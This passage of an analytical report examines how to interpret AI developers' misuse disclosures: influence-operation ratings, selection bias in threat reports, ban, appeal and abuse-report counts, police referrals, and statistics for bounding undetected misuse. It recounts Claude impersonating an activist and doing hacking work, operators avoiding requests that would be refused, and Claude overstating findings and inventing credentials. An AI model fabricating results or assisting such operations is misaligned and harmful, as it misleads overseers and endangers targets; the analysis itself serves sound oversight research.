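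Nimmo chose this approach because investigators can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, and often don't know what its operators wanted. In May 2016, Russian operatives secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic cultural centre and one in its defence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. The operatives had some success if they wanted a crowd, but failed if they wanted violence. Nimmo therefore describes the scale as a measure of potential impact. For example, a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate, but everyone else may reject it.

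A large audience doesn't show that AI helped the operators much. A user in the Rybar case generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI reasonably concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

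The sham International Burke Institute shows why a rating can quickly go out of date. Most posts promoting it had few views, though the Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation as a whole at the lower end of level three. OpenAI also checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

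OpenAI argued that the credible-looking institute the operation had built mattered more than the audience it had reached, because the operators could have used the institute for larger campaigns later. This forecast is plausible, but elaborate operations can also fail to find readers, and after a ban it is hard to know what would have happened.

### When a small audience is enough

Low engagement is good evidence of low harm when an operation aims to persuade the public, because posts that nobody sees can't persuade anyone. It is much weaker evidence when the operation aims to frighten, deceive or silence a few specific people.

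The user in the Takaichi case also reported on harassment of Chinese dissidents, and claimed that some had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not confirm most of this, but thought that the claims "should not be taken lightly". It did find that, as the user had described, X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, and searches for him turned up impostors. The account was still active at the end of November 2025. OpenAI did not give these operations a Breakout rating, and a rating would probably have added little.

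Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an even clearer example, an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. One operator had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style, then used Claude to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted impostor. The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

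Anthropic put this operation on level two of the Breakout Scale because its content spread mainly through the group's own media. That is correct by the scale's definition, but a person in Iran who confided in the false activist could be in danger even if nobody else ever read the conversation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the same objection more generally, arguing that the scale suits operations that try to go viral. It proposes a framework that also takes account of individual conversations with AI and how far false personas become part of a community. Anthropic had asked for something similar in April 2025.

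A rating is also limited by what investigators can find out. Anthropic gave a level-three rating to an operation that it linked to United Arab Emirates officials, explaining that it could not confirm the broad public attention or policy impact needed for a higher one. The operator had used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its overview, Anthropic lists the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in the case study it describes delivery only as the operator's goal and says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The overview is therefore not a reliable source on whether the testimony was delivered.

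Early detection can also make reach look low. Anthropic often sees an influence operation while people are still building it, and loses sight of it once it goes live. The French agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic banned the account before the sites had built a genuine audience. Their small readership is therefore weak evidence of how many readers a similar network would have if nobody stopped it. However, journalists and social media companies are more likely to notice an operation that reaches millions, so undetected operations may well have smaller audiences than detected ones.

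### Which cases get published

Anthropic warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse," so counting them can mislead readers about how common each kind of misuse is. For example, a developer might investigate 1,000 scams and 20 state-run operations in a year, then publish five of the scams, since most of them are much alike, and ten of the state-run operations. Two-thirds of its published cases would involve states, although states were behind only about 2 percent of the operations it investigated. Publishing more cases selected in the same way would not correct the error.

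Researchers have studied this problem in an older kind of threat report, the accounts of hacking campaigns that cybersecurity companies publish. Scholars and officials often use these accounts as their main source on such campaigns. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Commercial firms wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres such as the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto wrote 71.

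The researchers expected companies to favour attacks with unusual techniques, prominent victims and well-known attackers, because the companies use public reports to advertise their paid services. Activists and charities can rarely afford those services, and cheap methods often work against them. Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (about 4 percent) made it their main subject. Only eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 51 countries by 2018.

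The 13 percent figure doesn't prove much by itself, since nobody knows what share of all attacks targeted civil society. If the true share was also 13 percent, the reports were representative. The independent reports don't show the true share either, because research centres choose to concentrate on civil society, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers' case studies are more persuasive because they compare different accounts of the same attackers. The first case is APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. The Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in one APT28 campaign, second only to governments. The security firm SecureWorks put the figure at 36 percent in another. But of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. In the second case, five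 commercial reports covered a group that had attacked Tibetan activists. None mentioned the activists, although one included a web address with "tibetnews" in its list of technical traces. No commercial report covered the third case, a campaign against Tibetan activists and others that the Citizen Lab estimated had cost its operators about $1,000.

Three cases can't establish why each company left out what it did, and Maschmeyer and colleagues don't claim that they can. The companies may have good reasons. An industry figure quoted by Cybersecurity Dive argued that a firm sometimes has to focus on its area of direct expertise, and that publicly funded organisations should fill any gap.

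AI developers do not seem to share this bias. Dissidents and diaspora communities are the targets in nearly every surveillance case in Anthropic's September report, and in the largest influence case in OpenAI's February report. An AI developer sees what the attacker types, so it can learn about a victim who would never have bought its products. But AI developers probably do share the preference for unusual techniques, since Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found. These reports are therefore likely to leave out ordinary misuse, even where it does more harm in total.

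Developers sometimes learn of misuse from outsiders. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report came to light after outside tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and one from OpenAI. OpenAI itself began investigating a Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta. These tips are evidence that developers' own monitoring can miss, or be slow to find, operations that others have noticed. Nine selected cases are too few to estimate what share of operations monitoring catches, and they could not include an operation that no one noticed.

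### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

Developers' incentives are easiest to examine in a case that outsiders challenged. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of attempts succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

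Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let other security teams look for the same attackers. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up, or how often people had to step in. Jacob Klein of Anthropic replied that the company had shared the traces privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others.

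Private sharing helps the recipients, but the public still cannot check the account. SC Media noted in the company's defence that verification often takes time, since victims may want to finish their own investigations and governments have to coordinate before they accuse anyone. A lack of confirmation in the first few weeks was therefore weak evidence against the report. At that point, readers could accept some of its claims with more confidence than others.

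| Anthropic's claim | Support made public in November 2025 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used Claude in real break-ins | Anthropic's detailed account of activity on its own service | Strong, since few others could know better |
| They worked for the Chinese state | Overlaps with earlier groups, choice of targets, office hours, a pause on a Chinese holiday | Moderate, with some evidence withheld |
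| Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | The speed, volume and pattern of requests | Weak, since outsiders could not repeat the estimate |
| It was the first attack of its kind | No earlier documented case | Weak, since earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed |

The first claim is enough to refute the view that Claude plays no part in real break-ins. Beaumont and Easterly mostly question how useful the report is and how large the uplift was. Klein himself described a more modest uplift than the headline percentage suggests. He told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He also thought that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

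Anthropic's description of the attackers has since become more cautious. In November 2025 the company had "high confidence" that they were sponsored by the Chinese state, as The Stack reported. In September 2026 it called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This may be only a change of house style, but the later wording is safer to cite.

Some press coverage also overstated the report's findings. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and got into a handful. An article in the AI Incident Database gave Claude's speed as "thousands of requests per second", whereas the full report describes thousands of requests in total at peak, at several operations per second.

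Critics suspected that Anthropic's report was advertising. One security consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. The suspicion has some basis, because saying that a model did the work of a hacking team also promotes the model's abilities, and Anthropic ended by urging security teams to experiment with AI for defence. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that did not work, which an advertisement would probably have left out.

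Disclosure also brought unwelcome attention. Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. On December 2, two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the National Cyber Director about the attacks. Both letters are evidence that officials took the case seriously, but they drew on Anthropic's own account and so do not independently confirm it.

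A developer that had found a similar campaign and kept quiet would probably have avoided such letters, and would have given victims less material for a lawsuit. Wanting to impress customers leads developers to favour dramatic cases in which they eventually win, and fear of liability leads them to leave out cases in which safeguards failed badly or a victim might sue. These pressures don't cancel out, because they affect different cases. So when a developer publishes no cases of some kind of misuse, its reasons for staying silent are as relevant as its ability to detect that misuse.

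## Interpreting counts of bans, reports and police referrals

Enforcement counts include the ordinary cases that threat reports leave out, but they also depend on factors other than how common misuse is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. That increase would show that misuse of Claude grew almost eightfold only if everything else that affects the number of bans stayed the same.

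### The four factors in a count

A published count depends on how many people use the model, how often they misuse it, how much of that misuse the developer detects, and how its reporting rules treat each detected case:

published count = users × misuse per user × detection probability × entries per detected case

Multiplying the first two factors gives the amount of misuse, which is what most readers want to know. The last factor is below 1 if the developer gives some offenders a warning instead of a ban, or refers only the most dangerous ones to the police. It is above 1 if one case tends to produce several bans or reports. The figures in this example are invented.

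| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 120 million | 150 million |
| Cases of misuse per million users | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Total cases of misuse | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Detection probability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Entries per detected case | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Published count | 200 | 540 | 180 |

In the second year, misuse falls by 40 percent, but the count nearly triples because the developer detects more of it and files extra reports on some cases. In the third year, misuse doubles, but the count drops by two-thirds because offenders have moved to routes that the developer monitors less well, and the developer now warns many of them first.

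The factors also affect one another. When a developer bans accounts more readily, offenders open new ones, so one offender can account for many bans. The campaign to copy Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Developers also ban people who have done nothing wrong, and the formula leaves out these mistakes. Anthropic's figures on appeals give some idea of how often they happen. The table combines the totals Anthropic published for late 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and early 2026.

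| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 percent |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 percent |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 percent |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 percent |

In both of the last two periods there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, but appeals succeeded three times as often in 2026. Anthropic may have banned a larger share of innocent users, or its staff may have become more lenient. Mistakes can't explain most of the rise in bans. Even if 11 percent of the bans in 2026 were wrong, about ten million would remain. The true share of wrong bans is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

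Anthropic also describes the grounds for a ban more broadly than it used to. In August 2025 it mentioned only its usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Someone who plans meals with Claude from an unsupported country breaks these rules without harming anyone. The new wording may only describe what Anthropic was already doing, but the company doesn't break down its bans by reason, so readers can learn very little about fraud or hacking from the total.

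The fall from 1.1 million bans to 690,000 in early 2025 is just as hard to interpret, so it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that misuse of Claude was declining.

### Reports of child sexual exploitation

US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 items such as images and videos. In the first half of 2026 it filed 126,597 reports covering 126,226 items, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Both totals rose by 69 percent.

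Neither total is the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one item, for instance when it finds the same image in different accounts. It also files supplementary reports when it has more information about an especially serious case. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that only 48 percent of the images companies submitted that year were unique. If OpenAI's items were repeated as often, about 60,000 of the 126,226 would be unique.

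The 69 percent rise in OpenAI's reports may reflect more users, more uploaded images per user, better detection, or more attempts to exploit children. If ChatGPT's user base also grew by 69 percent, the number of reports per user didn't change. A change in how OpenAI splits cases into reports probably doesn't explain the rise, because reports averaged almost exactly one item in both periods. The 2024 law that widened companies' reporting duties is also an unlikely explanation, because it was in force in both periods.

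Anthropic says more about how it finds such material. In the first half of 2025 it reported 613 items and described only hash-matching, in which software compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. By January 2026 it had added classifiers, and it reported 5,005 items in the second half of 2025. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for abuse images without a known fingerprint.

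The new classifier therefore can't account for most of the rise. Hash-matching alone produced about 20 times as many entries as a year earlier, though the comparison is less exact because Anthropic had switched from counting items to counting reports. A longer list of fingerprints or more users uploading images could explain part of the increase.

A change in reporting rules can sharply raise the number of reports. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a new law made such reports compulsory. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the law and says the higher number gives a more realistic picture of the crime.

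By contrast, total reports of all kinds of exploitation fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let large platforms combine related reports, such as those about a single viral image. NCMEC (2025) attributed the rest of the decline not to less crime but to platforms reporting less and to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which limits what a platform can see.

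The label on a count can mislead readers about how much misuse the count includes. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but Amazon filed more than 1.1 million of them after it detected possible abuse material in data for training AI models. Amazon's reports contained no usable information about an offender or victim. Only about 182,000 of the other reports involved offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it.

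OpenAI's figures may soon change for reasons largely unrelated to the amount of abuse. In November 2026 the company introduced an image classifier that flagged 48 percent fewer images in early tests but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A company that adopted it and published its number of flags would appear to have almost halved the problem, even though it had confirmed as many cases as before.

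OpenAI also began to show warnings and suspend users for 24 hours, and it may close the accounts of repeat offenders, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. If bans fall afterwards, the warnings may have deterred people, or OpenAI may be giving offenders more chances before it bans them.

### OpenAI's police referrals

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over possible violence. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of users or conversations. It also did not say how many of the referrals led to arrests.

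Two hundred referrals would be about one for every 3.5 million of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in 2025. This low rate does not show that planned violence is equally rare, because most of the people OpenAI bans for violence are never referred to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers may dismiss a flagged conversation, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

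OpenAI staff could have made the same 200 referrals after finding 250 users who worried them and referring most of them, or after finding 20,000 and referring one in a hundred. The number of referrals would be close to the number of worrying users found in the first case, but would mostly reflect where OpenAI set its threshold for referral in the second.

A platform with a low enough threshold for referral could refer far more cases than the police could handle. YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, told a public inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if the company referred all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*.

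OpenAI's threshold for referring users to police may have changed. In June 2025 it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* (2026). In April 2026, after a user OpenAI had banned but not reported carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company described its criteria as flexible and said it might refer someone who had not spelled out the target, means and timing of an attack. Even if OpenAI published its referral count for 2025, a rise since then wouldn't necessarily mean that more users were planning violence.

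OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. In one, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where police arrested him and he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The case is evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest before an attack, but two examples chosen by OpenAI can't show how often that happens. The case also illustrates a small problem with counting referrals by country, since this one went to an American agency but concerned a man in Brazil.

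Referrals are different from the requests for data that governments send to OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. Those numbers depend mainly on which people the authorities already suspect.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company has said that it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but hasn't committed itself to particular figures. To make the 200 referrals informative, the report would have to contain:

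- monthly numbers of users, and of accounts flagged, reviewed, banned and referred over violence
- the wording of the referral threshold and the date of every change to it
- the number of different people referred, and how many of them had threatened a specific target
- the outcomes, as far as OpenAI knows them, including cases in which the police found no danger
- known attacks and plots by ChatGPT users whom OpenAI had not referred

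The monthly figures matter because OpenAI changed its safeguards partway through the period. At the end of October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the company may also pause the accounts of users whose chats ChatGPT repeatedly ends. ChatGPT may now cut some people off before they make a clear threat, so referrals could fall even if just as many people are planning violence.

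### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A developer can learn more from its bans by examining what the banned users were doing. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* for the 832 accounts already mentioned, which Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

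Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3 percent, used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account could score highly even if nobody had identified a victim. They say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

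Some evidence suggests that attackers really did change their behavior. The accounts used Claude more for tasks that usually come after a break-in, such as finding valid user accounts on the victim's network, and less for phishing and developing tools. This fits the researchers' view that more people with modest skills were using AI during live attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

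Better detection could explain all of the rise in the share of banned accounts that are medium risk or higher. Suppose 1,000 attackers use Claude in each half of the year, and 330 of them are medium risk or higher. In the first half, Anthropic bans and documents 40 percent of every kind of attacker, so 33 percent of the accounts it studies are medium risk or higher. In the second half, it concentrates on dangerous activity, and bans and documents 80 percent of the riskier attackers but only 30 percent of the others. It then studies 264 riskier accounts and 201 others, so the share rises to 57 percent although the mix of attackers has not changed.

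The study therefore describes the bans that Anthropic could analyse. It leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed, attackers who used another company's model, and banned users who left too little detail to classify. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor, so a group with ten accounts would count as ten actors.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* states that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing, but supports this with a rise in the share of riskier accounts. That share could have risen while the total number of attackers fell. The paper is much better evidence of what some hackers ask Claude to do than of how many hackers there are.

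### Figures that would make a count interpretable

Readers could draw firmer conclusions from a count if the developer published with it:

- the number of users and conversations on the services that the count covers, for the same period
- the number of separate people or groups behind the entries, as far as investigators can tell
- its estimates of coverage and recall, with the date of each major change in detection
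- its rule for what to count and, if the rule has changed, the total for one period under both versions
- a breakdown by reason and severity, with the number of decisions it later reversed

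## Calculating what few or no detections imply

A developer can estimate the total number of misuse cases by dividing the number it caught by its detection probability, d. But if it caught none, the estimate is zero whether its monitoring is excellent or nearly useless. A more informative figure is how much misuse there could have been without the developer detecting any.

### The upper bound when a developer finds nothing

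Suppose that d is 0.2 and that the developer's chance of catching one case doesn't depend on whether it catches another. The developer then misses a single case with probability 0.8, two cases with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and ten cases with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. With 14 cases, the chance of missing them all falls below 5 percent.

The number of cases also varies by luck from one period to the next, so it is more convenient to put the limit on the expected total, T, which is the average over many similar periods. If cases occur independently, the developer expects to detect dT of them, and the chance that it detects none is e^(−dT). Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the bound:

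e^(−dT) = 0.05

dT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

T ≈ 3 ÷ d

If d is 0.2 and the developer finds nothing, the upper limit on the expected total is 15 cases at 95 percent confidence. If d is 0.02, the limit is 150. "95 percent confidence" means that if the expected total were above the limit, the developer would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure is below the limit.

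The 3 in this formula also appears in the "rule of three" that doctors use. If none of n patients had a certain reaction to a treatment, the rule puts the upper 95 percent limit on the risk at 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a well-known example. An old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Radiologists give a new agent to 167 patients, and none of them has a serious reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions about 78 percent of the time.

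*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had caused no deaths or even no complications. But an AI developer can overlook misuse far more easily than a surgeon can overlook a death on the operating table. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

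If a developer searches 10 million conversations and finds no misuse, the rule gives an upper limit of three cases, provided the developer can recognise every case. With d at 0.2, the limit is 15 cases, or 1.5 per million conversations. If the developer had ten times as much traffic and still found nothing, the limit on the rate would fall to 0.15 per million, but the limit on the total would still be 15.

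The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of how much misuse took place. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule of three can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. Reporting that a developer with a d of 0.02 had missed 150 cases would be just as wrong as reporting that it had missed none.

The same method works for small counts. The table gives the upper 95 percent limit on the expected total.

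| Cases detected | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 15 | 150 |
| 1 | 9 | 24 | 237 |
| 3 | 16 | 39 | 388 |
| 5 | 21 | 53 | 526 |

Going from no detections to five multiplies the limit by about 3.5, but lowering the detection probability d from 0.2 to 0.02 multiplies it by 10. A developer that reports one or two cases therefore needs to explain its detection probability just as much as one that reports none.

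### How far a lack of detections should change a reader's mind

To calculate how likely it is that any misuse took place, readers need a prior, which is the probability they would have given that before they learned the result of the search. The upper bound alone is not enough.

Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone ran a serious operation on a model last year. In 1,000 imaginary years of this kind, 300 contain an operation. With d at 0.2, the developer catches the operation in 60 of those years and misses it in 240. In the other 700 years there is nothing to catch. The developer therefore finds nothing in 940 years, and in 240 of these, or 25.5 percent, there was an operation after all. If d is 0.95, it misses only 15 of the 300 operations, and the probability falls to 15 ÷ 715, or about 2 percent. For any prior p, the general formula is:

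probability after no detection = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The reader with a 30 percent prior learns very little when a developer reports no detection of an operation it would have missed four times out of five. If d were 0.02, the probability would fall only from 30 to 29.6 percent.

Readers who start from different priors will also reach different answers. After a search with a d of 0.95 finds nothing, someone who began at 60 percent is at 7 percent, and someone who began at 5 percent is at about a quarter of 1 percent. Choosing a "neutral" prior doesn't solve this, because Winkler and colleagues show that statisticians' usual neutral priors give very different answers when nobody has seen the event. These priors also tend to be unrealistic. Because they are symmetrical, they assign a 50 percent probability to the new contrast agent harming more than half of all patients.

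The researchers instead used what radiologists already knew about the old agent. They set the average of their prior at its risk of 0.15 percent and assumed a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients had no reaction, they calculated a 95 percent chance that the risk was below 0.11 percent, compared with the upper limit of 1.8 percent from the rule of three. The lower limit came mostly from the prior, so it is reliable only if the two agents are similar. For a new AI model, the nearest equivalent to this prior is experience with earlier models, which may be a poor guide if the new one is much more capable or attracts different users.

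### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out the conditions under which failing to find evidence counts against a hypothesis. The reasoner must not already be certain that the hypothesis is true, and must actually have searched. The evidence must also be more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given everything else the reasoner knows. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks.

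By this standard, a search that finds no misuse is some evidence of absence whenever d is above zero. It is no evidence about operations the developer had no chance of seeing. The people who built the chikungunya platform resembled the friend in the cabin when they made sure Claude did not receive requests it would refuse.

Stephens's conditions establish only the direction of the evidence, and its strength depends on d. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 paper by the geologist Thomas Sheppard, who credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, though, Bell argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that drifting ice had carried foreign rocks across Britain when the land was under water. Bell replied that the sea would have left traces all over the country,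 and that hardly any had turned up. His argument was strong because he had good reason to expect many traces. According to what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, absence is strong evidence only when a search would very probably have found the thing if it were there.

Brewer thinks the Probabilistic View leaves something out. Some geologists infer that the current episode of plate tectonics began within roughly the last billion years, because certain rocks it produces are almost entirely missing from earlier periods. Such old rocks might not have survived, so their absence is weak evidence. Brewer defends the inference anyway because it leads geologists to investigate whether the rocks would have survived. Similarly, an AI developer that detects little or no misuse in a year can ask what its monitoring would have to be like for that result to be informative, then test whether the monitoring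 meets that standard. Brewer's argument gives the developer a reason to run those tests, but only good results would justify more confidence that misuse is rare.

### Correcting for false alarms

The calculations so far assume that every detected case is real, which is usually true when investigators have confirmed each one. But a developer may publish only the share of conversations that its software flagged, and many flagged conversations will be harmless. Readers then have to correct for false alarms as well as for misuse that the software missed.

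The second correction requires the software's specificity, the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. A specificity of 99.95 percent means that it wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless conversations. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flags come from two sources, so:

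share flagged = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence here is the true share of misuse among the conversations that the software checked. Solving for it gives:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose that the software flags 0.10 percent of conversations, with a recall of 60 percent and a specificity of 99.95 percent:

prevalence = (0.0010 + 0.9995 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.0005 ÷ 0.5995 ≈ 0.083 percent

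In 10 million conversations, about 5,000 of the 10,000 flags mark actual misuse. Those 5,000 are 60 percent of all misuse, so there were about 8,300 cases, or 0.083 percent of conversations. If the specificity is 99.9 percent instead, harmless conversations alone would produce all 10,000 flags, and the estimated prevalence would be zero. The estimate is much less sensitive to recall. Raising recall from 60 to 90 percent lowers the estimate only from 0.083 to 0.056 percent.

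The estimate in this example therefore depends on a difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity, which is hard to measure. Suppose staff test the software on 3,000 conversations they know to be harmless, and it flags none of them. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, in which case every flag in real traffic might be false. To distinguish 0.05 percent from 0.1 percent reliably, staff would need tens of thousands of conversations they were sure were harmless.

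Reading a random sample of the flags is usually easier. If reviewers read 200 of the 10,000 and find that 100 are real, then about 43 to 57 percent of all the flags are likely to be real. With 60 percent recall, the prevalence is between 0.07 and 0.10 percent. This range depends on the reviewers judging the conversations correctly and on the recall figure being right, but not on an estimate of specificity.

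A pessimistic assumption about a test's false-alarm rate can make a positive result look more reassuring. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The paper calculates that she was certain to have the disorder if the test never gave false alarms. The probability was 4.9 percent if the false-alarm rate was one in 13,000, and 1.8 percent if it was three in 13,000, the upper limit from the rule of three. Assuming the higher, seemingly cautious rate therefore makes it easier to dismiss a real case of disease. In the same way, a developer that assumes a high false-alarm rate for its misuse monitor will conclude that more of its flags are false and that there is less misuse.

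Edwards and colleagues also give an example in which the corrected estimate is very uncertain. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4 percent. But the researchers had to take the test's specificity from another study, which included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95 percent interval would run from below zero to nearly 10 percent. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity from those 32 people.

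The formula can also give a negative prevalence. With 0.10 percent flagged, 60 percent recall and 99.8 percent specificity, it gives about −0.17 percent. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this happens often, and that the formula treats the test's accuracy as known when it never is. Some researchers replace negative answers with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does, but a reader could mistake the zero for a finding that there was no disease. Unless a negative answer is small enough to be due to chance, at least one of the inputs is wrong, perhaps because the software behaves differently in real traffic than in testing.

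### A good example from research on web pages

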